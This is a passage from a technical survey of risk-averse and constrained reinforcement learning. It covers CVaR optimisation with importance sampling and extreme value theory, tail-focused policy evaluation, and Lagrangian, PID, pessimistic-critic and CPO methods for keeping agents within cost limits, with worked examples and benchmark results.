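In the maze at α = 5%, CeSoR took the long route and had a mean return of 2 and a CVaR of −7. The standard CVaR gradient scored −32 on both because its agent never reached the target. Risk-neutral training had a higher mean of 4 but a CVaR of −63. A quantile critic that chose actions by their CVaR also scored −32.

In the driving task, the agent follows an erratic car for 30 seconds. The lead car chooses a manoeuvre 20 times per episode, with a 0.2% chance of an emergency stop each time, so about 4% of episodes contain one. At α = 1%, CeSoR's CVaR cost was 28% lower than the other methods'. It kept a longer distance from the lead car and avoided the rare collisions that occurred with the risk-neutral policy. The standard CVaR gradient had a worse CVaR than risk-neutral training. The conditions in this task are the lead car's whole sequence of manoeuvres, so the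 weight is again a product of 20 ratios, which clipping keeps in range.

In the third task, the agent decides how many servers to run for a website whose traffic suddenly doubles about once every 72 one-hour episodes. At α = 1%, CeSoR's CVaR cost was 44% below the risk-neutral policy's and 17% below that of the policy trained with the standard CVaR gradient. CeSoR's average cost was 7% above the risk-neutral policy's. CeSoR's policy normally ran five servers and added more at a peak, whereas the standard-gradient policy ran eight all the time.

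The family of distributions was a poor fit for the server task. The sampler could only raise the rate of traffic peaks, which produces episodes with several peaks when one would be right. CeSoR still did well when step 3 used the worst 20% of episodes, the usual setting, but the sampler failed at 30%. The failure was easy to spot because the sampled returns were no worse than the original ones. The confidence intervals for these training curves come from resampling episodes, so they do not show how much results would vary between training runs.

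### When the trainer cannot set the conditions

CeSoR requires control over at least part of the environment's randomness. A simulator usually allows this, and a company testing cars can choose to drive at dangerous hours. But nobody can rerun a stock market with more crashes, and a fixed dataset contains only the conditions that occurred. Someone also has to decide which quantities the sampler may change. In the maze, for example, changing only the starting position would not help. Mead and colleagues' return capping does not require control over the environment's randomness.

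The tail also depends on the policy, so it moves as the policy changes during training. Asness, Keith and colleagues (2026), in *Exponential Adaptive Smoothing and Importance Sampling for Optimization of the Conditional Value-at-Risk*, point out that the ideal sampler gives almost everything outside the current tail a probability of zero, so if it has picked the wrong outcomes, no later sample can correct it. Their method keeps every probability above zero while moving towards the tail, and they prove that it converges for convex problems, a class that excludes neural-network policies. Pieraccini and Vanzan (2025), in *An adaptive importance sampling algorithm for risk-averse optimization*, rebuild the sampling distribution at each step from an approximation of the objective that takes little compute, and run the more demanding simulation mainly where the approximation predicts a bad outcome.

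Sampling rare bad outcomes doesn't require control over the environment when the randomness comes from the agent itself. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) trains a second sampler to produce low-reward text more often, so that the language model trains more on its rare failures.

### Extrapolating from moderately bad episodes

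Extreme value theory needs no control over conditions. Its central result here, the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, concerns the amounts by which losses exceed a threshold u. For a wide class of distributions, these excesses approach one family, the generalised Pareto distribution, as u rises. The chance that an excess is larger than x is

(1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes the exponential e^(−x/σ). A positive ξ means a heavier tail, and at ξ ≥ 1 the tail is so heavy that its mean, and therefore CVaR, is infinite.

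The peaks-over-threshold method picks u, fits ξ and σ to the excesses and calculates CVaR from the fit. If a fraction p of episodes exceeds u, and s = p/α, then

CVaR = u + σ/(1 − ξ) · [ 1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ ],

or u + σ(1 + ln s) when ξ = 0. One way to fit the parameters is to match the mean m and the variance v of the excesses, which gives ξ = (1 − m²/v)/2 and σ = m(1 − ξ).

The maze's tolls are exponentially distributed, so the method is exact there. Five percent of short-route episodes exceed the threshold u = 44.4, by 32 on average. At α = 1%, s = 5 and the formula gives 44.4 + 32(1 + ln 5) = 127.9, which matches the earlier direct calculation. At α = 0.1%, it gives 201.5. A batch of 400 episodes contains, on average, fewer than one from the worst 0.1% but 20 above the threshold.

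Twenty excesses give a fairly good estimate of the mean but a poor estimate of the shape parameter ξ. If their standard deviation happened to be twice their mean, the estimate of ξ would be 0.375 instead of 0, and the estimated CVaR at 0.1% would be 361. Lowering the threshold gives more excesses, but the theorem describes them less accurately.

The larger assumption is that extreme losses continue the pattern of moderate ones. If the maze also had a 0.1% chance of losing 10,000 points, the CVaR cost at α = 1% would rise by roughly 1,000. But two in three batches of 400 would not contain the event, and it could not be predicted from the other tolls. Importance sampling could produce the event, but only if someone had included it among the adjustable conditions.

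### From one parameter to a neural network

Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, used this estimate to train policies. Their method, POTPG, runs n episodes, fits the tail and computes CVaR. It then shifts one policy parameter slightly and repeats the episodes with the same threshold and the same random numbers, so that the change in CVaR comes from the policy and not from luck. It divides that change by the size of the shift to estimate the gradient for that parameter.

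The method has to choose the threshold again at every update, so it automates the choice. It tries 20 thresholds, from the 79th to the 98th percentile of losses, and applies a goodness-of-fit test to each. It then picks the lowest one above which the Pareto curve fits adequately. If none passes, it uses the ordinary average of the worst losses instead.

In a simulated problem with α = 0.2% and 2,000 episodes per update, the ordinary average used four observations per update. POTPG approached the best parameter faster, and its advantage grew with heavier tails. The losses in this test followed a generalised Pareto distribution exactly, which is the most favourable case for POTPG.

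A harder test used a bank that has sold a six-month share option and protects itself by trading shares and other options every week. The policy's only parameter is the fraction of one risk to offset. At α = 0.1%, a brute-force search with a million simulated price paths per setting found that the best fraction was 0.60. POTPG came closer to this value than the ordinary average did. Its advantage was larger with 1,000 paths per update, where the ordinary average depends on a single path, than with 10,000. Neither method converged to the true optimum, since both estimates are biased in finite samples.

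Shifting parameters one at a time is impractical for a neural network. With 2,000 episodes per shift, even the 8,200-parameter network described earlier would need more than 16 million episodes for one update. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) avoids this by differentiating the CVaR formula. The matched mean and variance are smooth functions of the losses, and in the paper's hedging problem the losses are smooth functions of the network's parameters. One backward pass therefore gives the gradient for every parameter, with the threshold held fixed. This method requires a differentiable simulator, whereas the standard CVaR gradient also works with discrete actions and unknown dynamics.

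When the test rejects the Pareto fit at all 20 candidate thresholds, this method also uses the ordinary CVaR estimate for that update, which then depends again on a few extreme losses. Passing the test is only weak evidence that the tail is Pareto, because a test on few excesses seldom rejects a fit. Pérez Mendoza and Godin also distinguish between passing the test and having a Pareto tail. Their proof that the tail estimate converges to the true CVaR assumes an exact Pareto tail, which no test can establish. They do not report how often training fell back on the ordinary estimate.

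Their main experiment hedges an option on a share that trades at 100. The option pays out only above 140, a level the price rarely reaches without a sudden jump. A network with four hidden layers adjusts the hedge on each of 63 days, and training minimises CVaR at α = 0.1%. The two versions differ only in how they estimate that CVaR. In about the first 15 passes through the data, the extreme value version improved faster and varied less across four runs. After about 20 passes, both versions had similar CVaR on validation data.

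The final test used 100,000 ordinary price paths and 3,000 extreme ones, on which the option's payoff was in its top 0.1%. The table shows the hedging error, which is how far the hedge falls short of the payoff.

| Hedging error | Ordinary paths, standard CVaR | Ordinary paths, extreme value | Extreme paths, standard CVaR | Extreme paths, extreme value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.31 | −1.31 | 17.49 | 10.03 |
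| Median | −0.63 | −0.40 | 16.52 | 9.13 |
| 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Maximum | 50.09 | 48.80 | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The extreme value policy lost much less than the standard policy on extreme paths and about the same on ordinary ones. This advantage held for training sets of 50,000 to 400,000 paths. However, there was no lasting difference in validation CVaR, which both policies were trained to minimise. The extreme-path test doesn't measure CVaR, because it selects paths by the option's payoff, and the worst 0.1% of payoffs need not produce the worst 0.1% of hedging losses. The errors on the two samples also look somewhat inconsistent. About 100 of the 100,000 ordinary paths should be extreme, and the standard policy's error should exceed 49.22 on about five of those, yet its largest error on the whole ordinary sample is 50.09.

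Other papers use the Pareto curve inside a distributional critic, where it replaces the poorly estimated outer quantiles for each state and action. *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (2023) does this in an actor-critic method, and *EX-DRL* (2024) does it for option hedging. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies extreme value theory to cost constraints. *Ordered Policy Optimization* (2026) fits the curve to the largest importance weights (probability ratios) that arise in PPO training.

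### Measuring the tail of a finished policy

During training, the policy changes after every batch, so a sampler tuned to its failures soon becomes outdated. Evaluation holds the policy fixed, and all the samples can go towards estimating one quantity. In *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) study how to allocate a limited number of queries when the evaluator can restart the system in any state and take any action. Each query gives one reward and one next state. The evaluator uses all the queries to estimate the transition probabilities, then works backwards from the last step to estimate the distribution of returns and its CVaR.

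The method gives each state-action pair g an influence σ_g, the standard deviation of the effect that a single query has on the CVaR estimate. If a pair can come up at several steps, one query affects the estimate through all of them, so σ_g is the standard deviation of the summed effects. With n_g queries for pair g, the mean squared error is approximately Σ σ_g²/n_g. For a fixed budget, this error is smallest when n_g is proportional to σ_g, which survey statisticians call Neyman allocation. For two pairs with influences 3 and 1 and a budget of 400 queries, an equal split gives an error of 9/200 + 1/200 = 0.05, while 300 and 100 queries give 0.04.

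How often the policy visits a pair, or how much the pair's rewards vary, can be a poor guide to the pair's influence. Suppose an episode consists of one step, and two pairs are equally likely. The first gives a reward of 0 with probability 10% and 5/9 otherwise, and the second gives 1/3 or 2/3 with equal probability. Both have mean 1/2 and variance 1/36. At α = 10%, the worst tenth of episodes consists of the 5% with reward 0 and another 5% with reward 1/3. More queries to the second pair would not improve the estimate, because none of its rewards falls below 1/3, the boundary of the worst tenth.

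The influences depend on the unknown transition probabilities, so the method first estimates them from a pilot with equal queries for every pair. It then allocates most of the fresh queries according to these estimates and spreads the rest evenly. A short pilot can miss rare disasters. If a pair leads to disaster on average once in 100 queries, a pilot of 20 queries for that pair misses it 82% of the time. If all 20 results then look alike, the estimated influence is zero, and the pair that matters most gets almost no further queries.

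The anchored version protects against this by averaging the influence-based shares with shares based on how often the policy visits each pair. With a large enough budget, its error is at most twice the best achievable. The protection fails if the policy also rarely visits the pair that leads to the disaster.

Bourigault and colleagues saw the problem in tests where language models answered multiple-choice questions and then reviewed their own answers. With six model calls per run, the plain method had 1.38 and 1.77 times the error of equal allocation for two of six models. The anchored version's error was between 6% and 9% of equal allocation's for all six. On CliffWalking, a small grid task with 149 state-action pairs, the plain method's error at α = 10% was 76% lower than that of complete episodes with the same number of transitions, and 41% lower than that of an allocation by visits. But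 when influence was spread evenly over all pairs, the plain method had four to five times the error of equal allocation, because the pilot used up queries and its noisy estimates skewed how the rest were allocated.

A tail-specific score is unnecessary when fewer than a fraction α of runs fall short of the maximum return. The tail then contains every imperfect run and some perfect ones, so CVaR is a fixed linear function of the mean, and the best allocation for the mean is also the best for CVaR. Reviews of financial calculations came close to this case, and a score based on the mean did at least as well as a tail-specific one.

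The method requires few enough states to query one by one. The multiple-choice tests reduce each state to one of ten answers and one of nine confidence levels, which gives 91 distributions to sample, including the starting prompt. A robot with 60 continuous readings has too many states to list, so its evaluator has to use complete episodes.

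## Lagrange multipliers for average-cost limits

The methods so far improve a single total, the return. A CMDP has two totals, reward and cost, and the linear program that handles both exactly needs a table of states. In large problems, the usual approach is to subtract λ times the cost from the reward and to adjust λ, the Lagrange multiplier, during training until the average cost meets the limit. The multiplier replaces the fixed penalty weight, which Ray and colleagues argued nobody can choose in advance.

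### From a limit to a price

The Lagrangian of a CMDP is

L(π, λ) = E[R] − λ(E[C] − d), with λ ≥ 0.

Suppose we fix a policy π and minimise L over λ ≥ 0. If the policy exceeds the limit, raising λ without bound pushes L towards minus infinity. If the policy stays within the limit, the minimum is at λ = 0, where L equals E[R]. Maximising this minimum over π is therefore the same as solving the constrained problem.

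The primal-dual method reverses the order. It finds the best policy for a given λ, which defines the dual function

D(λ) = max over π of L(π, λ),

and then looks for the λ that minimises D. For a given λ, the term λd is a constant, so the agent faces an ordinary problem with the reward r − λc. The search for λ is easy because D is a maximum of straight lines and therefore convex. Its slope is d − E[C], measured under the best policy for that λ, and a step downhill gives

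λ ← (λ + η(E[C] − d))₊,

where η is a step size. With η = 0.01 and a limit of 25, an average cost of 45 raises λ by 0.2, and an average cost of 15 lowers it by 0.1.

Training a policy to convergence for every new value of the multiplier λ would take far too long, so practical algorithms alternate between a small policy update and a small update to λ. The classical convergence proofs require λ to change much more slowly than the policy. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a toolkit for automated driving, follows this rule by using a far larger step size for the policy than for λ.

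### The zero-gap theorem

D(λ) is never below the best return within the limit, because the penalty term cannot lower L for a policy that respects the limit. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest D(λ) and that best return. Non-convex problems often have a positive gap, and a CMDP is not convex in the policy's action probabilities. But Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that a CMDP's gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy keeps its average cost strictly below the limit (Slater's condition).

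Their proof uses the state-action frequencies of the linear program. Let P(d) be the best return under limit d. If the frequencies of the best policies for two different limits are averaged, some policy has the resulting frequencies. Since reward and cost are linear in the frequencies, this policy's return and cost lie halfway between those of the other two. The curve P(d) is therefore concave, so a straight line can touch it at d and stay on or above it everywhere else. The slope of this line is the optimal λ, which is the extra return from permitting one more unit of cost.

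The theorem covers the set of all policies, but a network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues call a network ε-universal if it can match any policy's action probabilities in every state with a total error of at most ε. The mismatch in the state-action frequencies is then at most ε/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.001 per state can grow to 0.1. The resulting loss of return is proportional to ε and grows with the horizon and the size of the multiplier.

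Most networks for continuous actions are not ε-universal for small ε, because they output a single bell curve. Such a curve cannot represent an even mixture of two distant actions without also giving probability to the actions in between. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their convergence result also assumes that the learner gets within a fixed distance of the best policy for every λ, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network.

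They tested the theory on a small grid where the agent had to avoid an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When a shortest-path algorithm found the exact best policy for each λ, the duality gap effectively vanished. With only one policy-gradient step per update of λ, the gap shrank more slowly. Grouping states into coarser blocks widened it, and with the coarsest blocks the agent did not learn a successful policy.

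The theorem also depends on one fixed set of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability can lie anywhere in a range. The duality gap in this example is positive unless the range is a single point.

### The right price may not give the right policy

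A zero gap means that the dual problem has the right value, but the best λ may still not lead to the right policy. Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions, one with reward 1 and cost 2 and the other with reward 0 and cost 0, and the cost limit is 1. If the agent takes the first action with probability p, the return is p and the expected cost is 2p, so the best policy has p = 1/2 and a return of 0.5. The Lagrangian is p(1 − 2λ) + λ.

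| λ | Best p | Cost | D(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | Any | Anything from 0 to 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |

The lowest D(λ) is 0.5, which equals the best return within the limit. But at λ = 0.5 every policy scores the same, including the one with a cost of 2. A greedy learner that starts at λ = 0.45 with η = 0.1 always takes the costly action, measures a cost of 2 and raises λ to 0.55. It then never takes the action, measures a cost of 0 and lowers λ back to 0.45, so the cycle repeats forever. A smaller η keeps λ closer to 0.5, but the policy still switches between always taking the costly action and never taking it.

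Averaged over the updates, the cost is 1 and the return is 0.5, so one could store the successive policies and draw one at random for each episode. Deploying only the last policy gives either twice the permitted cost or no reward. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) addresses this limitation of weighted rewards by adding the multipliers to the state and letting them keep changing while the agent acts, so that the agent switches between behaviors and achieves the right average.

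### PPO, TRPO and soft actor-critic

A policy gradient method needs an advantage for each action, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. The Lagrangian version trains separate critics for reward and cost and combines their advantages:

A = A_R − λA_C.

If an action has a reward advantage of 3 and a cost advantage of 2, the update makes it more likely at λ = 1 and less likely at λ = 2. PPO uses the combined advantage in its usual objective, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set amount per update, typically 20%. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which directly limits the distance between the old and new policies, can use the same combined advantage. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the code changes as relatively small. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* page lists versions of up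 to six algorithms. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) uses the PPO version with a learned cost function.

Separate critics for reward and cost matter because λ can change quickly, and a single critic trained on r − λc would be out of date after every change. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) also divides the combined gradient by 1 + λ. At λ = 9, the reward then has weight 0.1 and the cost 0.9, so a large λ does not produce a huge policy update.

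Soft actor-critic takes its actions from the current policy but its states from stored experience. Its actor minimises

α log π(a|s) − Q_R(s,a) + λQ_C(s,a),

where Q_R and Q_C are the critics' estimates of future reward and cost. Here α is not a risk level but the weight of the bonus for random behaviour. Off-policy methods often update λ from Q_C as well, instead of from measured episodes. The units then need care. A cost of 0.025 per step adds up to 25 over 1,000 steps, but its discounted total at γ = 0.99 is only about 2.5, so an undiscounted limit has to be converted before anyone compares it with a discounted critic.

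### Oscillation and PID control

A network's policy changes gradually, so it swings instead of jumping. In the two-action example, let p and λ follow their gradients at equal speed:

p′ = 1 − 2λ and λ′ = 2p − 1.

Together these give p″ = −4(p − 1/2), the equation of a spring without friction. If p swings between 0.3 and 0.7, the cost swings between 0.6 and 1.4 forever. The multiplier lags the cost by a quarter of a cycle, so it peaks just as the cost falls back to the limit and pushes the cost below it.

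Stooke and colleagues saw the same quarter-cycle lag when they trained Doggo, the four-legged robot, on the Button task. They point out that the ordinary update is what engineers call integral control, since λ is a running sum of past violations. Their PID controller adds a proportional term and a derivative term. After each batch with average cost J, it computes

Δ = J − d, I ← (I + Δ)₊, ∂ = (J − J_previous)₊,

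λ = (K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)₊.

The integral term K_I I accumulates past violations and keeps λ above zero once the cost has settled at the limit. The proportional term K_P Δ depends on the current violation and disappears as soon as the violation does. The derivative term K_D ∂ is positive when the cost is rising, even below the limit, and zero when the cost is falling. Setting K_P and K_D to zero recovers the ordinary method. The following example uses a limit of 25, a previous cost of 20, K_I = 0.01 and K_P = K_D = 0.02.

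| Cost | Integral | Proportional | Derivative | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 45 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 35 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 25 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |

With the integral term alone, λ would still be at its highest in the last row, when the cost is already back at the limit. With the full controller, λ peaks when the cost does. In the two-action example, the proportional term adds −4K_P p′ to the spring equation, which acts as friction and makes the oscillations die out.

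On Safety Gym, Stooke and colleagues found oscillation or slow-settling overshoot in most tasks with the ordinary update. Raising K_I alone removed the oscillations but lowered the return, because λ then jumped between extremes. On the hardest Doggo task they studied closely, adding a proportional term damped most oscillations for K_I above 0.0001 and kept returns high for K_I up to about 0.1. In all four tasks they compared, with four runs per setting, the proportional term reduced total violations over training across a wide range of K_I. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot on Doggo's Button task and slowed the cost's approach to the limit.

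The right λ also depends on the units of reward. Multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies the optimal λ by ten, so a controller with unchanged gains is too weak. Stooke and colleagues therefore rescale the cost gradient to match the length of the reward gradient. With this change, training on PointGoal1 looked nearly the same when they scaled the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates the disturbances acting on the cost and compensates for them. Its form includes the ordinary and PID updates as special cases.

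### Sensitivity to the multiplier

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used 2,480 training runs of 35 million steps each to measure how much λ matters. They trained PPO on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, using ten seeds for each. The best multiplier differed between tasks and between cost limits within a task, even though they had rescaled the gradients as Stooke and colleagues suggest. The trade-off between return and cost was also uneven. On PointCircle1, lowering the cost limit below about 20 greatly reduced return, while raising it above that level increased return only slightly.

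They then compared three ways of setting λ at two limits per task, which makes 16 settings.

| How λ is set | Best return within the limit | Average cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at the best value from the sweep | 2 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Ordinary update | 7 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Proportional and integral terms | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

On PointGoal1 with a limit of 25, all three methods exceeded the limit. The fixed multiplier's poor results are consistent with the two-action example, where the correct multiplier leaves the cost undetermined. On PointCircle1, the multiplier chosen for a limit of 25 led to an average cost of 4.75. On the Walker2d velocity task with a limit of 400, the average cost was 410, with a standard deviation of 319 across seeds.

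The study is weaker evidence against PID control, because Spoor and colleagues tested only one configuration, with K_P = K_I = 0.0001 and no derivative term. At that setting, a violation of 20 adds only 0.002 to λ through the proportional term, so there was little damping to measure. Their broader advice to test every method at several cost limits still holds, because the ranking of methods changed with the limit even within a single task.

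### Why off-policy learning underestimates cost

When λ is positive, the actor is trained to favor actions with a low estimated cost, and some estimates are low only because of error. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 26, and each estimate is independently 5 too high or 5 too low with equal probability. The lower of the two estimates is 21 three times out of four and 31 otherwise, an average of 23.5. If the limit is 25, λ then tends to fall even though the true cost is over the limit. With ten such actions, the average drops to about 21. The critic's targets also use these estimates, so the error spreads to earlier states.

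*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) explains why an error in the cost estimate does more harm than an error in the reward estimate. A reward critic can be far off and still rank actions correctly, but the cost estimate has to be right in absolute terms because the multiplier update compares it with a fixed limit. Off-policy learning adds error because the stored data come from older policies. Wu and colleagues compared the cost estimates of the Lagrangian version of soft actor-critic with the measured costs of 100 episodes, and found that the algorithm severely underestimated costs and often violated the limit.

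On-policy methods also underestimate cost. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared the critics' cost estimates with the average over 1,000 episodes. The estimates were consistently too low under both PPO-style training with a PID multiplier and a trust-region method. To raise them, they add an artificial cost near remembered unsafe states.

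One partial remedy is to update the multiplier without using the critic. Moghimi and Ávila Pires, for example, periodically run new episodes and adjust λ based on the outcomes measured in those episodes. However, the actor still relies on the critic to distinguish low-cost actions from high-cost ones.

Wu and colleagues' method, CAL, makes the critic pessimistic. It trains several cost critics and uses their mean plus k standard deviations, so actions on which the critics disagree look expensive. To steady the training, it also replaces λ in the actor's update by

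max{0, λ + ρ(estimated cost − d)},

where ρ sets the strength. This is the augmented Lagrangian method, and it works much like the proportional term in PID control. Without the pessimism, CAL never learned to meet the limit on two of the harder button tasks. Without the extra term, its performance oscillated severely. *CSPO* (2026) cautions that augmented Lagrangian methods typically use the same ρ to correct the policy and to raise λ, which can itself cause oscillation.

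Wu and colleagues also tested CAL on a real advertising platform with 47,244 advertisers, where the policy could change only once a week. In the fourth week, CAL brought in almost four times the payments that soft actor-critic with a PID multiplier did. CAL missed advertisers' return targets 17.3% of the time, compared with 23.1% for the other method.

Exploration needs its own limit, because an off-policy agent may collect data with a more exploratory policy than the one it is training. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) shorten each exploratory change to the action so that the predicted cost stays within the limit where possible. They also pool the quantiles of several cost critics and discard the lowest ones to counter underestimation. They note that the method does not effectively control the cost of collecting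 data early in training, when the critics are still unreliable.

### Keeping the pressure on inside the limit

*SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) addresses a different weakness. Once the policy meets the limit, λ falls, reward dominates the objective, and the policy drifts back over the limit. SGPC adds a second multiplier, μ, that does not fall.

For each stored state, SGPC compares the actor's proposed action with small random variations of it, 16 or 64 candidates including the original. It scores each candidate by its predicted cost above the limit plus 0.1 times the size of the change, and selects the one with the lowest score. If the limit is 25 and the original action has a predicted cost of 28, its score is 3. A change of size 0.5 that lowers the predicted cost to 26 scores 1.05, so it is selected if no other candidate scores lower. The actor's loss then includes μ times the distance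 between its action and the selected one. μ grows whenever SGPC finds a better action and never decreases, so the penalty applies at full weight again if the policy leaves the safe region. The corrections affect only training, and the agent still executes its own actions.

The method also uses the measured cost of recent episodes to correct the cost critic's average error. Liu and colleagues call this a heuristic because the stored states and the recent episodes have different distributions.

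The table gives average return and average cost for three versions of soft actor-critic at a limit of 25, over five seeds with 100 test episodes each.

| Task | Ordinary multiplier | PID multiplier | SGPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant velocity | 1,331 / 22.1 | 1,618 / 27.9 | 2,886 / 7.0 |
| HalfCheetah velocity | 3,322 / 195.3 | 2,521 / 3.0 | 2,658 / 0.0 |
| Hopper velocity | 932 / 17.1 | 1,128 / 34.1 | 1,121 / 4.0 |
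| Walker2d velocity | 921 / 27.1 | 1,608 / 17.1 | 2,831 / 1.5 |
| Humanoid velocity | 5,974 / 0.5 | 5,697 / 8.9 | 6,006 / 0.0 |
| PointGoal1 | 20.6 / 21.3 | 26.2 / 26.5 | 25.6 / 12.6 |
| CarGoal1 | 34.8 / 25.9 | 34.8 / 23.1 | 31.8 / 13.0 |
| PointButton1 | 32.6 / 26.9 | 33.2 / 22.0 | 29.4 / 14.4 |

SGPC met the limit on every task and had much higher returns on Ant and Walker2d. On the navigation tasks, it used only about half the permitted cost and had somewhat lower returns than the PID version. An exact solution would normally use all of the permitted cost when a higher cost allows a higher reward, so SGPC is more cautious on these tasks than the CMDP requires. On PointGoal1, TD3 with a PID multiplier also met the limit of 5, with a cost of 3.4, and had a return of 22.8, compared with 18.7 for the soft actor-critic version of SGPC.

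Five seeds are few for results this uneven. The ordinary multiplier's cost of 195 on HalfCheetah has a standard deviation of 389, which would result if four seeds hardly ever broke the speed limit and the fifth did so almost constantly. SGPC's results also depend on the number of candidates. On PointGoal1 it returned 25.6 with the default of 64, but about 20 with 16, 256 or 1,024. On Hopper, where the default is 16, using 64 raised the average cost from 4.0 to 41.9, well above the limit.

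## Trust regions, projections and penalties for average-cost limits

A learned multiplier changes only after a batch of episodes has cost too much or too little, so policies can exceed the limit during training even if the final one stays within it. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) instead picks the update with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted cost is within the limit. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) introduced CPO for neural-network policies in *Constrained Policy Optimization* and proved a bound on how far a single update can exceed the limit. The bound is too loose to be useful with ordinary settings, but in practice the policy's cost usually ends up near the limit.

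### One update of CPO

To predict the cost of a new policy π from data on the current policy πₖ, CPO starts from an exact identity:

J_C(π) = J_C(πₖ) + E[A_C(s,a)] / (1 − γ).

J_C is the expected total cost, and A_C is the cost advantage relative to πₖ. The expectation is over the states and actions of π, but π has not been run yet, so CPO uses the states that πₖ visited. The resulting prediction has the correct value and slope at πₖ but becomes less accurate as π moves away from it.

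CPO therefore limits each policy update with a trust region. The KL divergence, which measures how much the old and new policies' action probabilities differ, may not exceed δ when averaged over the visited states. For a policy that draws one motor's torque from a bell curve of fixed width, δ = 0.01 lets the mean shift by about 0.14 standard deviations.

With thousands of parameters, this problem is still too hard to solve exactly, so CPO simplifies it again. Let x be the change in the parameters, g and b the gradients of predicted reward and cost, and c the current cost minus the limit. CPO solves

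maximise g·x subject to c + b·x ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ,

where the Fisher matrix H describes how fast the KL divergence grows in each direction. When both caps bind, the solution is

x = H⁻¹(g − νb)/κ.

Here ν is the weight on cost in this update, and κ scales the step to fit the trust region. CPO finds both by solving the dual problem, which has a closed-form solution when there is only one cost limit. H is too large to invert, so CPO approximates H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b with the conjugate gradient method, an iterative solver.

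In an example with two policy parameters, H equal to the identity matrix and δ = 0.005, a step can be at most 0.1 long. The reward gradient is (40, 30), the cost gradient is (50, 0), and the current cost is 22 against a limit of 25. Ignoring the limit, the best step is (0.08, 0.06), which gains 5 points of reward but raises the predicted cost to 26. CPO instead takes (0.06, 0.08), which gains 4.8 points and keeps the predicted cost at exactly 25. The multiplier ν on the cost limit is 0.35, and CPO recomputes it at the next update.

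Because the true functions are curved, CPO then checks the step against the sampled data and shortens it until the KL divergence and the predicted cost are within their limits.

Sometimes no step in the trust region can satisfy the limit. If the current cost were 32, the largest possible reduction would be 50 × 0.1 = 5, which would leave the cost at 27, still above the limit. CPO then takes a recovery step, (−0.1, 0), which lowers the cost as much as possible and ignores the reward, which here falls by 4 points.

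### What the bound is worth

If an update solves the trust-region problem exactly, before the linear approximation, the new policy's expected cost is at most

d + √(2δ)·γ·ε/(1 − γ)²,

where ε is the size of the new policy's average cost advantage in the state where it is largest. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the second term is 0.141 × 0.99/0.0001, or about 1,400. Against a limit of 25, the bound therefore permits a cost of about 1,425. If no step costs more than 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100 under any policy at all, so the bound excludes nothing. With ε still at 1, reducing the permitted excess to 1 would require steps 1,400 times shorter, with δ at about 5 × 10⁻⁹.

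One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from summing the error over the remaining steps, and the other arises because changing an action also changes which states the agent visits later. The bounds in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* have the same squared factor. The paper notes that they loosen as γ approaches 1 unless the trust region shrinks, and that neither its bounds nor CPO's include errors in estimating advantages and costs.

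CPO remains usable because typical errors are much smaller than the worst case, and because each update measures the cost afresh, so errors do not build up unnoticed. If one step overshoots the limit, the next has to bring the predicted cost back to it. Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on simulated robots that had to run in a circle without leaving a narrower safe zone, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. They found that CPO kept the cost near the limit throughout training. A learned multiplier with the same trust region usually met the limit by the end of training but not during it. With the four-legged robot, for example, the cost spiked when the robot learned to run. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations on the simplest robot's tasks but could greatly reduce the return.

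To add a safety margin, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) raises the cost of each step by the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon. This almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors.

Those errors come from using the old policy's states, from the linear and quadratic approximations, and from stopping the iterative solver early. Sampling adds another error. If the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 30, the average over 20 episodes has a standard error of 6.7, which is more than a quarter of the usual limit. Checking the step cannot reveal this error because the check uses the same episodes.

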